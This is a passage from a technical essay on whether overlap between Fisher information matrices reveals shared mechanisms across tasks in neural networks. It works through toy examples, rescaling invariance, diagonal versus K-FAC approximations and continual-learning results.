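On task A, the slopes of the output with respect to w₁, w₂ and v are (1, 0, 2). The slope for w₂ is zero because its input is zero, and the slope for v is 2 because v multiplies the neuron's activation, which is 2. On task B, the slopes are (0, 1, 2). Squaring the slopes gives the Fisher diagonals, which are (1, 0, 4) for task A and (0, 1, 4) for task B.

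| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the diagonals | 16/17 | 0.94 |
| Fréchet overlap | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| Fisher alignment (full matrices) | 16/25 | 0.64 |
| Task2Vec distance | 1 − 0.25/1.25 | 0.80 |

The first three scores suggest that the tasks have a lot in common, yet the neuron detects f₁ on one task and f₂ on the other. All the similarity comes from v, whose Fisher entry reflects how strongly the neuron fires and how much that matters, but not what made it fire. The Task2Vec distance comes closer to the truth because its normalization stops the large entry for v from dominating. (All these scores also depend on how the weights are scaled, even when the function stays the same.)

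Deleting weights shows the difference. Setting w₁ to zero reduces the output on task A from 2 to 0 and leaves task B unchanged. Setting w₂ to zero does the reverse, and removing the neuron reduces both outputs to 0. The tasks therefore share a component and its effect on the output, but the component responds to different inputs in each task.

This is a fair test of premise 3 even though the tasks use different incoming weights, because researchers often measure overlap one layer at a time, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did. The output layer here contains only v, and its Fisher entry is 4 on both tasks. The overlap in that layer is therefore a perfect 1 on each of the first three scores, and the Task2Vec distance is 0. Yet the signal that v carries means something different in each task.

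A better objection is that the neuron does the same thing on both tasks: it fires when either feature is present. Whether that description is sensible depends on the features. If f₁ marks the word "dog" in English text and f₂ marks "chien" in French, it is natural to say that both tasks use the neuron to detect dogs. If f₂ marks an opening bracket instead, "dog or bracket" is a list of two unrelated things. The weights, gradients and Fisher matrices are identical in both cases, so no score computed from them can distinguish the cases.

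The same choice arises in parameter decomposition. The incoming weights (2, 2) could be one mechanism or the sum of two, (2, 0) and (0, 2). All three have rank one, and each input needs only one piece either way, so simplicity and minimality don't distinguish between these options. Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that favours pieces needed on fewer inputs. For 1,000 inputs split evenly between the tasks, the penalty per input is proportional to log₂(1,001) = 9.97 for the single piece and log₂(501) = 8.97 for the pair, so the method would favour two mechanisms. The researchers say they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice.

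They added it partly because the problem appeared in practice. In some of their decompositions, a single rank-one piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. It contributed to one when the incoming activations pointed strongly along its input direction, and to the other when they pointed strongly against it. So two computations can depend on the same weights even at this fine scale.

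### One algorithm, two sets of weights

The inference also fails in the other direction. Give each feature its own neuron:

y = v₁ · relu(w₁f₁) + v₂ · relu(w₂f₂), with both incoming weights equal to 2 and both outgoing weights equal to 1.

The network handles the two features the same way, by doubling them. But the slopes for (w₁, v₁, w₂, v₂) are (1, 2, 0, 0) on task A and (0, 0, 1, 2) on task B. Fréchet overlap and Fisher alignment are both 0, and the Task2Vec distance is 1, its maximum.

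Something similar happens in trained networks. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two sums had separate input and output units. They then froze the weights and searched for a subset sufficient for each sum. The two subsets barely overlapped. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut its accuracy from 100% to 2% and left the second sum at 100%. The network had learned two copies of the same function, but the copies may use different algorithms, because the experiment didn't examine the steps inside each one.

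In a companion experiment, addition and multiplication used the same input and output units, and the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. That fits the permuted-digit experiment, where overlap was highest near the ten labels the tasks shared.

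Larger models also perform the same function with different parts. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models matching questions about images and text, such as how many bananas appear in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they identified the *circuit*, the set of components most responsible for the answer. On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components, and only 12% within the parts that read the question. Yet each circuit worked nearly as well when the researchers replaced its question-reading parts with those from the other. The parts that processed the picture or the list were not interchangeable.

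Even within one model, a group of components that overlaps less between two tasks can be more similar in function than a group that overlaps more. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, compared the attention heads CodeLlama-13B uses to track objects already in a box with those it uses for objects added later. They sorted both sets into four groups by role. The group that links objects to boxes had few heads in common across the two cases, but it was the most interchangeable, while a different group had the most heads in common.

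A score of zero for duplicate algorithms is right for a developer who wants to change one skill without harming another, because the copies occupy separate weights. But it misleads a researcher who wants to know whether the network solves both problems in the same way.

### Overlap as evidence

Defenders of Fisher overlap can accept all this and claim only that premise 3 tends to hold, not that it always does. Their best argument has two parts.

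Shared weights limit how different two computations can be. A neuron with fixed weights always gives the same response to the same incoming activations, and a rank-one component of a weight matrix can write in only one direction, whatever the task. Any difference between the two computations must therefore come from what reaches the shared weights or from what happens afterwards.

The second is that training may favour reuse. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses networks whose units only add up weighted inputs, with preset switches that turn pathways on or off for each input. The network must apply the same mapping on all M² routes from M input sources to M outputs. Every route that passes through a weight contributes to its training updates. If P routes share a hidden layer, that layer learns at a rate proportional to P/M², and the layers on either side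 learn at a rate proportional to √P/M². With ten sources and ten outputs, P/M² is 1 if all 100 routes share the hidden layer and 0.01 if each route has its own. The shared pathway therefore learns the mapping first and leaves little error for the others to correct.

This bias toward sharing became reliable only when training covered about 40% of the routes, and it disappeared when the initial weights were large. The double-addition networks had just two routes, each with its own inputs and outputs, which may be why they learned separate copies. More importantly, every route in the theory applies the same mapping, so there is a common computation to share. The result supports the idea that networks reuse a computation when two tasks both need it, but it doesn't imply that tasks with overlapping weights need the same computation.

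*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks with ReLU units. The network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to list the object's properties, some of which applied in only one context. It learned as if it had four pathways, and each pathway for context-specific properties operated in two of the contexts. These pathways also produced some wrong outputs, which other pathways learned to cancel. Two contexts would therefore depend on many of the same weights, but a shared pathway could produce the right answer in one and an error that other pathways correct in the other. Adding contexts or layers strengthened this tendency to reuse units. Li and Subramani are more optimistic about reuse in language models, suggesting that components common to many tasks may carry out general operations, such as retrieving information from the prompt,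 that help a model cope with new situations.

High overlap is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when it rarely occurs without one. Suppose that half of all task pairs share a mechanism and that 90% of those pairs have high overlap. If 10% of the other pairs also have high overlap, then high overlap raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 50% to 90%. If 60% of the other pairs have it, the probability rises only to 60%. The second case is more likely near a network's output when the tasks use the same labels, as in the permuted-digit experiment.

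## How rescaling the weights changes the overlap

A second problem with Fisher overlap, also visible in the one-neuron network, is that rescaling the weights can change the score without changing what the network does. In y = v · relu(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂), task A turns on only f₁ and task B turns on only f₂. Halving w₁ and w₂ from 2 to 1 lowers the neuron's activation from 2 to 1 on both tasks, and doubling v from 1 to 2 compensates, so every output and ablation result stays the same.

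The slopes, however, change. The incoming weights now pass through a larger v, so their slopes double, while the slope for v halves because the activation halves. The Fisher diagonals change from (1, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 4) to (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1).

| Score | w₁ = w₂ = 2, v = 1 | w₁ = w₂ = 1, v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the diagonals | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Fréchet overlap | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.64 | 0.04 |
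| Task2Vec similarity (1 − distance) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

More generally, if v = c and both incoming weights are 2/c, the Fréchet overlap is 4/(c⁴ + 4), which takes every value between 0 and 1 as c varies.

Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of task pairs within one network. Suppose the neuron has a second outgoing weight of 1, leading to a second output, and task C turns on f₁ but evaluates only the second output. Tasks A and B then share an outgoing weight, and tasks A and C share an incoming one. The diagonal cosine is 0.94 for A and B and 0.06 for A and C. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones swaps these values.

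### The transformation rule

Halving and doubling weights like this is a *reparameterization*, which means describing the same function with different weight coordinates or different weight values. Let J be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which old weight i changes as new weight j changes. By the chain rule, the new gradient is Jᵀ times the old one. Putting this into the definition of the Fisher matrix gives

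F′ = E[Jᵀ∇log p ∇log pᵀ J] = JᵀFJ.

J factors out of the average because it is the same for every input and answer. Martens uses this to show that the Fisher and the empirical Fisher both follow the rule. The Hessian generally doesn't, because it gains an extra term from the curvature of the coordinate change. In the example, J is diagonal with entries 2, 2 and ½, so the rescaling multiplies the Fisher's diagonal entries by 4, 4 and ¼.

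The rescaled network's Fisher matrix is as accurate as the original's. Raising v from 1 to 1.1 in the original network has the same effect as raising it from 2 to 2.2 in the rescaled one. The formula ½dᵀFd gives a KL divergence of 0.02 for both, because the step d is twice as large in the rescaled network and the Fisher entry is a quarter as large.

The overlap scores don't correct for rescaling. With M = JJᵀ, the trace of the new matrix is tr(FM), and the numerator of Fisher alignment becomes tr(F_A M F_B M). M cancels out of the score if it is a multiple of the identity matrix, as it is for a rotation or for one common factor applied to every weight. It doesn't cancel in general, because dividing by the trace or the norm removes only a single overall factor, and rescaling can change each weight by a different factor.

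### What Task2Vec cancels

Task2Vec's similarity stayed at 0.20 because rescaling a weight multiplies both tasks' entries by the same factor, which cancels when Task2Vec divides each entry by the sum of the two. Rotations and other changes that mix weights can still change the similarity. For example, describing w₁ and w₂ by their sum and difference raises it from 0.20 to 1.

The full method also loses some of this protection, because it averages the Fisher values within each filter before normalizing them. Suppose a filter has two weights, with Fisher values of 3 and 1 on task A and 1 and 3 on task B. Both averages are 2, so both normalized values are 0.50. Now double the signal that the first weight multiplies, and halve every weight that multiplies it. The outputs stay the same, but the first weight's Fisher values quadruple to 12 on task A and 4 on task B. The averages become 6.5 and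 3.5, and the normalized values become 0.65 and 0.35.

The estimator also makes the overlap depend on how the weights are scaled. To keep the values stable when a task has few photographs, Achille and colleagues estimate the Fisher in a way that effectively adds the same constant to every entry, and that constant doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. Adding 1 to each entry in the three-weight example would give a similarity of 0.86 before rescaling and 0.54 after. The constant shrinks as the dataset grows, so the effect should be largest for tasks with few photographs.

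### The dispute over flat minima

Researchers met the same difficulty earlier, when debating a popular explanation for why trained networks do well on new data: training finds *flat minima*, settings of the weights around which the loss rises slowly in every direction. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the weights can make a minimum sharper. In a network with relu units, multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α leaves the function unchanged but divides the first layer's curvature by α². Rescaling can therefore make the largest curvature at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily high without changing how well the network does on new data.

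An experiment gives a sense of how much this possibility matters. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small image classifier many times under different settings, then rescaled its layers by random factors between 5 and 25. After the rescaling, measures based only on the Hessian correlated very weakly with the gap between training and test error. Their own measure multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weight vector, so the rescaling did not affect it. Its best version had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap. Rescaling a single neuron still changes their measure, and they define a separate one for that case.

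Fisher overlap can be corrected in a similar way, by multiplying each diagonal entry by the square of its weight. The entries then measure sensitivity to percentage changes in the weights instead of absolute ones. After this correction, each version of the three-weight network has the diagonals (4, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 4), with a cosine and a Fréchet overlap of 0.50. But a weight of zero always gets a score of zero, however sensitive the predictions are to it.

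*Minimum sharpness* (2021) instead uses the lowest curvature among all equivalent rescalings. In the example, minimizing the sum of the Fisher diagonals over these rescalings would set all three weights to √2, which again gives an overlap of 0.50. The two methods may give different overlaps in larger networks.

The overlap is harder to correct in transformers, the networks behind most language models, because rescaling is only one of their symmetries. An attention head compares tokens using the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse mixes the weights in each but leaves the product unchanged. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that this is why sharpness had seemed to predict so little about how well transformers generalize. After accounting for these symmetries, they found a strong correlation between sharpness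 and generalization on both text and images. Normalizing weight by weight, as Task2Vec does, would not remove the effect of this kind of symmetry from a comparison of Fisher matrices.

Da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measure sharpness on the resulting space. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, does the same and proves that the resulting measure of flatness equals the average squared length of the gradients on that space when the loss is squared error and the fit is perfect. For unit noise, this average is the counterpart of the Fisher's trace. But Miyagawa must still choose how to measure length on that space, and the result depends on the choice.

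### An unstated metric

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) traces the inconsistency to this choice of length. A *metric* is a matrix G that gives a step d the squared length dᵀGd. Researchers who don't mention a metric are usually assuming the identity matrix, under which a change of 0.1 counts equally in every weight. In new coordinates the metric should become JᵀGJ, the same rule the Fisher follows. Researchers who still use the identity matrix after changing coordinates have switched to a different measure of length without noticing.

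In the example, the identity matrix should turn into a diagonal matrix with entries 4, 4 and ¼. Dividing the new Fisher diagonal on task A, (4, 0, 1), by these entries gives back (1, 0, 4). A version of Fisher alignment that uses G⁻¹F in place of F would stay at 0.64 in any coordinates.

The geometric account fully resolves the case in which someone gives the same weights new names or units, but not the case in which two networks store different weights, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave for future work. Suppose two engineers have networks that compute the same function, one with weights (2, 2, 1) and the other with weights (1, 1, 2), and both use the identity metric. Neither has changed coordinates, so neither has anything to correct, yet the first gets an alignment of 0.64 and the second gets 0.04. Still, the account makes explicit that any cosine between Fisher matrices depends on a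 prior decision about which changes to different weights are equally large.

### Measuring one task against the other

It is possible to avoid an outside metric by using one task's Fisher matrix to measure the other's. Kristiadi and colleagues show that the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian at a minimum, do not depend on the coordinates. The same algebra works with F_A in place of G and F_B in place of H:

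(JᵀF_AJ)⁻¹(JᵀF_BJ) = J⁻¹(F_A⁻¹F_B)J.

Multiplying a matrix by J⁻¹ on the left and J on the right doesn't change its eigenvalues, so every smooth invertible change of coordinates preserves them. Each eigenvalue is task B's sensitivity divided by task A's for a particular combined change to the weights.

One example is the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both inputs have mean square 1 and their mean product is 0.9 on task A and 0 on task B. The eigenvalues of F_A⁻¹F_B are 0.53 and 10, so task B is about half as sensitive as task A when both weights rise equally, and ten times as sensitive when one rises as much as the other falls. Changing the units of x₁ so that w₁ becomes ten times smaller raises Fisher alignment from 0.74 to 0.99 but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

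The method needs an invertible F_A, which large networks rarely have. It fails even for the three-weight network because of the same symmetry that makes the ordinary scores unreliable. Raising w₁ and w₂ and lowering v in proportion affects neither task, so F_A has a zero eigenvalue.

Engineers usually handle singular matrices by *damping*, or adding a small multiple of the identity matrix. But the result then depends on the coordinates again, unless the added matrix is transformed along with the Fisher. For example, adding 1 to each diagonal entry of F_A gives a single nonzero eigenvalue of 2.3 for the original three-weight network and 4.8 for the rescaled one.

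Approximating the Fisher matrix also weakens the guarantee of invariance. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) compares gradients from two inputs using a dot product weighted by the inverse Fisher matrix. This dot product has the same value in all coordinates. (Fisher alignment averages the squares of unweighted dot products, so it could use the same weighting.) But for the approximation used in practice, the paper proves invariance only when each layer is multiplied by a constant.

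### The weights that training produces

Defenders of the ordinary scores can reply that nobody rescales a trained network before measuring it. Training produces one particular set of weights, and the training algorithm behaves differently in different coordinate systems.

The reply is somewhat persuasive even for the three-weight network. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² + w₂² − v² constant while the neuron is active, because training changes w₁² + w₂² and v² at the same rate. If the weights start near zero, this quantity stays near zero, and a network that learns both tasks ends up with w₁ and w₂ at about 1.19, v at about 1.68, and a Fréchet overlap of one third. But the overlap depends partly on how the network is initialized. If the quantity starts at 7, training leads to the original network and an overlap of 0.80, and if it starts at −2, to the rescaled one and an overlap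 of 0.20.

The evidence is stronger for Adam, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately and so depends on the choice of axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the weight space, and that results worsened as the rotations mixed more of the weights. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam performed significantly worse when training a rotated version of a 125-million-weight GPT-2 model.

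Rotation can also change what a network learns. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained small networks to separate two classes of points. With Adam, the boundary between the classes was curved, but rotating the data by less than six degrees made it straight. Rotation does not affect gradient descent in this way.

These results justify using the stored coordinates to answer questions about further training, such as which old skills the next updates will damage. They give weaker support to claims about mechanism, because the two versions of the three-weight network currently compute the same outputs and respond to the same ablations, even though they might forget at different rates if training continued.

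The reply doesn't clearly favour the identity metric either. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that gradient descent implies that metric, while Adam implies one based on squared gradients. If the training algorithm determines how to measure length, networks trained with Adam need a different overlap score.

### What an invariant score still measures

A score that is invariant to every smooth change of coordinates cannot identify which components the sensitivity belongs to, because such a change can mix weights from different neurons and layers. The guess that two tasks share components depends on that information. Requiring invariance only to changes within each layer would keep some of it but give a weaker guarantee of invariance.

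Invariance to rescaling also does not support premise 3, the step from using the same weights to running the same computation. In the output layer of the three-weight network, the Fisher entry for v is the same on both tasks before and after rescaling. F_A is invertible here and F_A⁻¹F_B is exactly 1 whatever the units of v, even though v carries a different signal in each task.

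## What the diagonal approximation leaves out

The choice of coordinates matters even more when a score uses only the diagonals of the Fisher matrices. Most scores do, because the full matrices take up too much storage. A full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. At four bytes per entry, it takes up 4 terabytes for a model with a million weights and about 256 million terabytes for a language model with 8 billion. The diagonal for that language model takes up 32 gigabytes.

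Keeping only the diagonal means assuming that the weights are "locally independent", as *SLE-FNO* (2026), a study of continual learning, puts it. In the formula ½dᵀFd, the cost of changing several weights together becomes the sum of the costs of changing each one alone. (Task2Vec goes further and averages the diagonal within each filter.)

### Two tasks with the same diagonal

Suppose task A is the earlier linear example, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs have mean square 1 and a mean product of 0.9. Task B is the same except that the inputs usually move in opposite directions, with a mean product of −0.9. The Fisher matrices are

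F_A = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and F_B = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]].

In task A, x₂ is close to x₁, so the output is close to (w₁ + w₂)x₁ and depends mainly on the sum of the weights. In task B, x₂ is close to −x₁, so the output is close to (w₁ − w₂)x₁ and depends mainly on their difference.

| Change to the weights | KL divergence on A | KL divergence on B | Estimate from either diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
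| Raise both by 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Raise w₁ and lower w₂ by 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.01 |

Both diagonals are (1, 1), so the diagonal Fréchet overlap is 1 and the Task2Vec distance is 0. The full matrices give a Fréchet overlap of 0.44 and a Fisher alignment of

(1 + 1 − 0.81 − 0.81) / (1 + 1 + 0.81 + 0.81) = 0.38 / 3.62 = 0.10.

Rotating the coordinates makes the difference visible on the diagonal. If the new weights are (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2, the diagonals become (1.9, 0.1) for task A and (0.1, 1.9) for task B, and all the off-diagonal entries are zero. The cosine between the diagonals is now 0.10, the same as the alignment between the full matrices, which the rotation doesn't change. One rotation can make both matrices diagonal here because they have the same eigenvectors. Two tasks' matrices usually don't, and then no single rotation can do this.

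Diagonals can also understate the similarity between tasks. If the output's slopes with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) on one task and (1, 2) on another, the cosine between the Fisher diagonals is 0.47, but the cosine between the full matrices is 0.64.

On both tasks, the model multiplies the inputs by the same weights and adds the results, so the low alignment between A and B doesn't show that it has two mechanisms. The full matrices describe more accurately which weight changes matter, but inferring a mechanism from them still requires premise 3.

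In a trained network, the diagonal can be a very small part of the Fisher matrix. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.09 between a task's full Fisher matrix and its diagonal. Because the diagonal approximation keeps the diagonal entries and sets the rest to zero, this cosine equals the diagonal's norm divided by the full matrix's norm. Its square, about 0.8%, is the diagonal's share of the sum of the squared entries.

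### Restoring the entries within a layer

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, is a compromise between the diagonal and the full matrix. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, explain how it works for a layer that multiplies its input activations by a matrix of weights:

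1. **Separate the layers.** K-FAC keeps the entries for pairs of weights in the same layer and sets the entries for pairs in different layers to zero.
2. **Factor the gradient.** The slope for the weight from input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ, where aⱼ is the input activation and gᵢ is the slope of the log-probability with respect to output i of the layer. The Fisher entry for two weights in the layer is therefore the average of gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ.
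3. **Average the factors separately.** K-FAC replaces this with the average of gᵢgₖ times the average of aⱼaₗ.

The method then stores only two matrices per layer, one for the inputs and one for the output slopes. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other (their *Kronecker product*) gives the approximation for the whole layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have 2 million entries in total, compared with a trillion for all pairs of weights.

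K-FAC recovers F_A and F_B exactly in the sum-and-difference example. The model has one layer and one output, and the squared slope g² averages 1 for every input, so averaging the factors separately gives the same result as averaging their product.

K-FAC can get even the diagonal of the Fisher wrong when the slopes depend on the activations. Suppose a weight's input a is 2 on half the examples, where the slope g is 0, and 0 on the other half, where g is 2. The product ga is always zero, so the weight's true Fisher entry is 0. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of g², which is 2, by the average of a², also 2, and gets 4.

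K-FAC also omits every interaction between layers. In the earlier three-weight network, y = v · relu(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂) with w₁ = w₂ = 2 and v = 1, raising w₁ by 0.2 and lowering v by 0.1 barely changes the output on task A, where only f₁ is on, because the two changes nearly cancel. The full Fisher matrix assigns this change a penalty of zero, but K-FAC assigns it 0.04 because it drops the entry that links w₁ to v.

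### Penalties with and without the missing entries

Continual learning offers a direct test of how much the off-diagonal entries matter, because researchers can build the same penalty from different approximations of the Fisher matrix. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) does this with a method closely related to elastic weight consolidation. The method uses a bell curve, called a Laplace approximation, to summarize what earlier tasks imply about the weights. It penalizes changes that the curve makes unlikely, and the Fisher matrix sets the curve's width in each direction.

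They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on 50 versions of the permuted-digit task in turn. With K-FAC, average accuracy after all 50 tasks was over 90%, almost as high as for a network trained on all the data together, while the diagonal version did substantially worse. At each of the three penalty strengths they plotted, K-FAC was more accurate on the first task, on the most recent task and on average. They found no strength at which the diagonal version matched K-FAC's balance between remembering the first task and learning the latest one.

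The sum-and-difference example suggests why. To retain task A, the network must keep the sum of its weights close to its learned value. When the sum changes, the diagonal penalty underestimates the increase in task A's loss by a factor of 1.9, so it needs to be 1.9 times stronger. But at that strength, when the difference changes, which task B depends on, the penalty is 19 times the actual increase in task A's loss.

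A second experiment fits this explanation. Ritter and colleagues trained a network on five image datasets in turn, and average accuracy at the end was 82.7% with the diagonal approximation and 85.4% with K-FAC. The gain from K-FAC was 0.7 points on the first dataset and rose with each later one, reaching 5.3 points on the last. But the later datasets were also harder, which may explain part of the increase.

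Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked out the effect mathematically for a linear network that learns two tasks in turn. A few hidden variables generate both the inputs and the correct outputs of each task. The tasks can be similar in their features (how the hidden variables produce the inputs) or in their readout (how they produce the outputs). If a is the feature similarity and b the readout similarity, retention of the first task without any penalty is

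1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1),

where 1 means no forgetting and 0 means doing no better than before training. With identical features and unrelated readouts, retention is −1, so the network does worse on the first task than if it had never learned anything.

A penalty based on the exact Fisher matrix keeps retention close to 1 at any similarity, provided that the inputs have many more dimensions than there are hidden variables and the features aren't nearly identical. A diagonal penalty doesn't guarantee this. With few hidden variables, the first task constrains only a few combinations of weights, but the diagonal penalty also penalizes changes to the rest. For example, if x₁ and x₂ were always equal, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount wouldn't affect the output, but a diagonal penalty would still penalize the change.

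The diagonal penalty did much better than this theory predicts in a network with a hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on a version of the permuted-digit task. Its retention was much closer to that of a layer-by-layer Fisher approximation than to that of a penalty treating all weights equally. Hiratani suggests that many hidden units are inactive on any given input, which makes the diagonal sparse and leaves more weights free to change. The linear result therefore explains how a diagonal penalty can fail, but doesn't reliably predict how badly it will fail in other networks.

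More recent experiments have tested the approximations on larger models. Porrello and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on each of eight datasets, then added all eight weight changes to the original model. During each run, a penalty discouraged changes that would affect the model's outputs on the other seven datasets. They used the Fisher matrix for squared error and a linear approximation of the network. The table gives average accuracy (%) after adding the changes at full strength.

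| Model, smallest to largest | No penalty | Diagonal | K-FAC | Eight separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 92.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 91.6 | 93.8 |

On the two smaller models, the diagonal gave about a third of K-FAC's improvement. On the largest it gave none.

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, compared the diagonal and K-FAC approximations in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They taught an earlier version of the model 1,125 invented facts, removed the parts of the resulting weight change estimated to harm the finished model's mathematical ability most, and added the rest to the finished model. The diagonal method scores each weight by its Fisher entry times the square of its change. The K-FAC method scores combined changes to the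 weights along the eigenvectors of each layer's two small matrices.

Removing 0.1% of directions with K-FAC left the model with 99.5% accuracy on the new facts and 39.0% on three mathematics competitions. The diagonal method had to remove 1% to match the mathematics score. Wu and colleagues note that diagonal scores can be "greatly suboptimal" when changes to different weights are tightly coupled, as can happen within one weight matrix.

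In the two-weight model, if training on task B raises w₁ by 0.2, the loss on task A increases by 0.02. The diagonal method can remove this increase only by cancelling the whole change. K-FAC can remove just the part that affects w₁ + w₂, which leaves w₁ raised by 0.1 and w₂ lowered by 0.1. The increase in task A's loss then falls to 0.001, and the change that matters to task B remains.

### Splitting alignment within and between layers

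These experiments compare approximations of one task's matrix at a time. Sweeney examined how leaving out entries affects the comparison between two tasks. The comparison does not require storing either matrix, because Fisher alignment can be computed from squared dot products between the two tasks' gradients. Each dot product is a sum of contributions s₁, s₂ and so on, one from each layer (or other block of weights). With two layers, squaring the sum gives

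(s₁ + s₂)² = (s₁² + s₂²) + 2s₁s₂.

The terms in brackets on the right come from the entries within layers, and 2s₁s₂ comes from the entries between layers. If the two layers contribute 3 and −3, the gradients are at right angles overall, even though they overlap in each layer. A score that uses only the entries within layers would miss this cancellation.

To turn this into an exact formula, Sweeney writes each Fisher matrix as F = D + O, where D holds the within-block entries and O the cross-block entries. Then

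alignment(F₁, F₂) = w_D × alignment(D₁, D₂) + w_O × alignment(O₁, O₂),

w_D = ‖D₁‖‖D₂‖ / (‖F₁‖‖F₂‖) and w_O = ‖O₁‖‖O₂‖ / (‖F₁‖‖F₂‖).

There are no mixed terms because D and O never have nonzero entries in the same position. The weights w_D and w_O sum to 1 if the ratio of ‖O‖ to ‖D‖ is the same for both tasks, and to less than 1 otherwise.

In the three-weight network, the gradients are proportional to (1, 0, 2) on task A and (0, 1, 2) on task B, where the last entry is for the output weight v. The within-layer alignment is 16/17, or 0.94. The cross-layer alignment is 0, because v interacts with w₁ on task A and with w₂ on task B. The full alignment is 0.64, the average of these two values weighted by 17/25 and 8/25. The evidence that v carries a different signal on each task is therefore in the cross-layer entries, which a diagonal or K-FAC comparison leaves out.

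Sweeney measured the split in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using 20 fine-tuned copies and 50 pairs of tasks. The norm of the cross-block entries was on average 2.75 times that of the within-block entries, which therefore made up only about 12% of the sum of squares. For language models, Sweeney used 30 subjects from the MMLU exam as tasks, with 100 examples per subject, and measured a subset of each model's weights.

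| Model | Pairs compared | Mean gap between full and within-block alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 50 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0.33 |
| Eight models with 67–72 billion weights | 100 each | 0.16 to 0.46 |

The gap was small in the vision transformer because the cross-block alignment was similar to the within-block alignment, even though the cross-block entries dominated the matrix. A formula based on the split gives a tight upper limit on the gap, so Sweeney considers the within-block score a reliable substitute in language models too. But using that limit requires measuring the cross-block alignment, and a tight limit does not mean the gap is small. A difference of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 could easily change which tasks look most alike.

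Even within one layer, K-FAC can rank pairs of tasks badly, so it may be a poor measure of overlap even if it works well as a penalty. For the final layer of ViT-B/16, Sweeney compared the exact alignment with a version that averages activations and output errors separately, as K-FAC does. The correlation across 40 pairs was −0.34, so pairs that looked more similar on the approximation tended to be less similar on the exact score. In ResNet-50, another image network, the correlation was 0.98 across 75 pairs.

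### Protecting one task and comparing two

Still, the diagonal often works well for limiting forgetting. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, a diagonal penalty reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, despite the cosine of only 0.09 with the full matrix. Li and colleagues found that weighting the penalty by the diagonal Fisher worked significantly better than penalizing every weight equally. One reason may be that sensitivity is concentrated in a few weights. Wu and colleagues found that the 1% of weights with the largest diagonal entries accounted for nearly 75% of the diagonal estimate of how much an update would disturb the model.

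A penalty can succeed without identifying which combinations of weights a task uses, because researchers can compensate for its errors by making it stronger. In the two-weight model, multiplying the diagonal penalty by 1.9 makes it at least as large as the true increase in loss from any change, on both task A and task B. For n weights, multiplying by n is always enough, at least for small changes. The stronger penalty keeps the network from forgetting the old task, though the network may learn new tasks less well.

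An overlap score cannot be adjusted by multiplying a diagonal by a constant, because this leaves both the Fréchet overlap and the cosine unchanged. Tasks A and B have the same diagonal, so the same penalty protects both. The penalty's success on each task would not show that one depends on the sum of the weights and the other on their difference, let alone whether the network performs the same computation on both.

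## Degenerate, redundant and dominant directions

Fisher overlap can mislead even when researchers compute the full matrices and agree on the coordinates. A network may rely on weights that have no Fisher information, so two tasks can share those weights and still have an overlap score of zero. A single very sensitive direction that nearly every task shares can also bring the score close to 1.

### Weights in use without Fisher information

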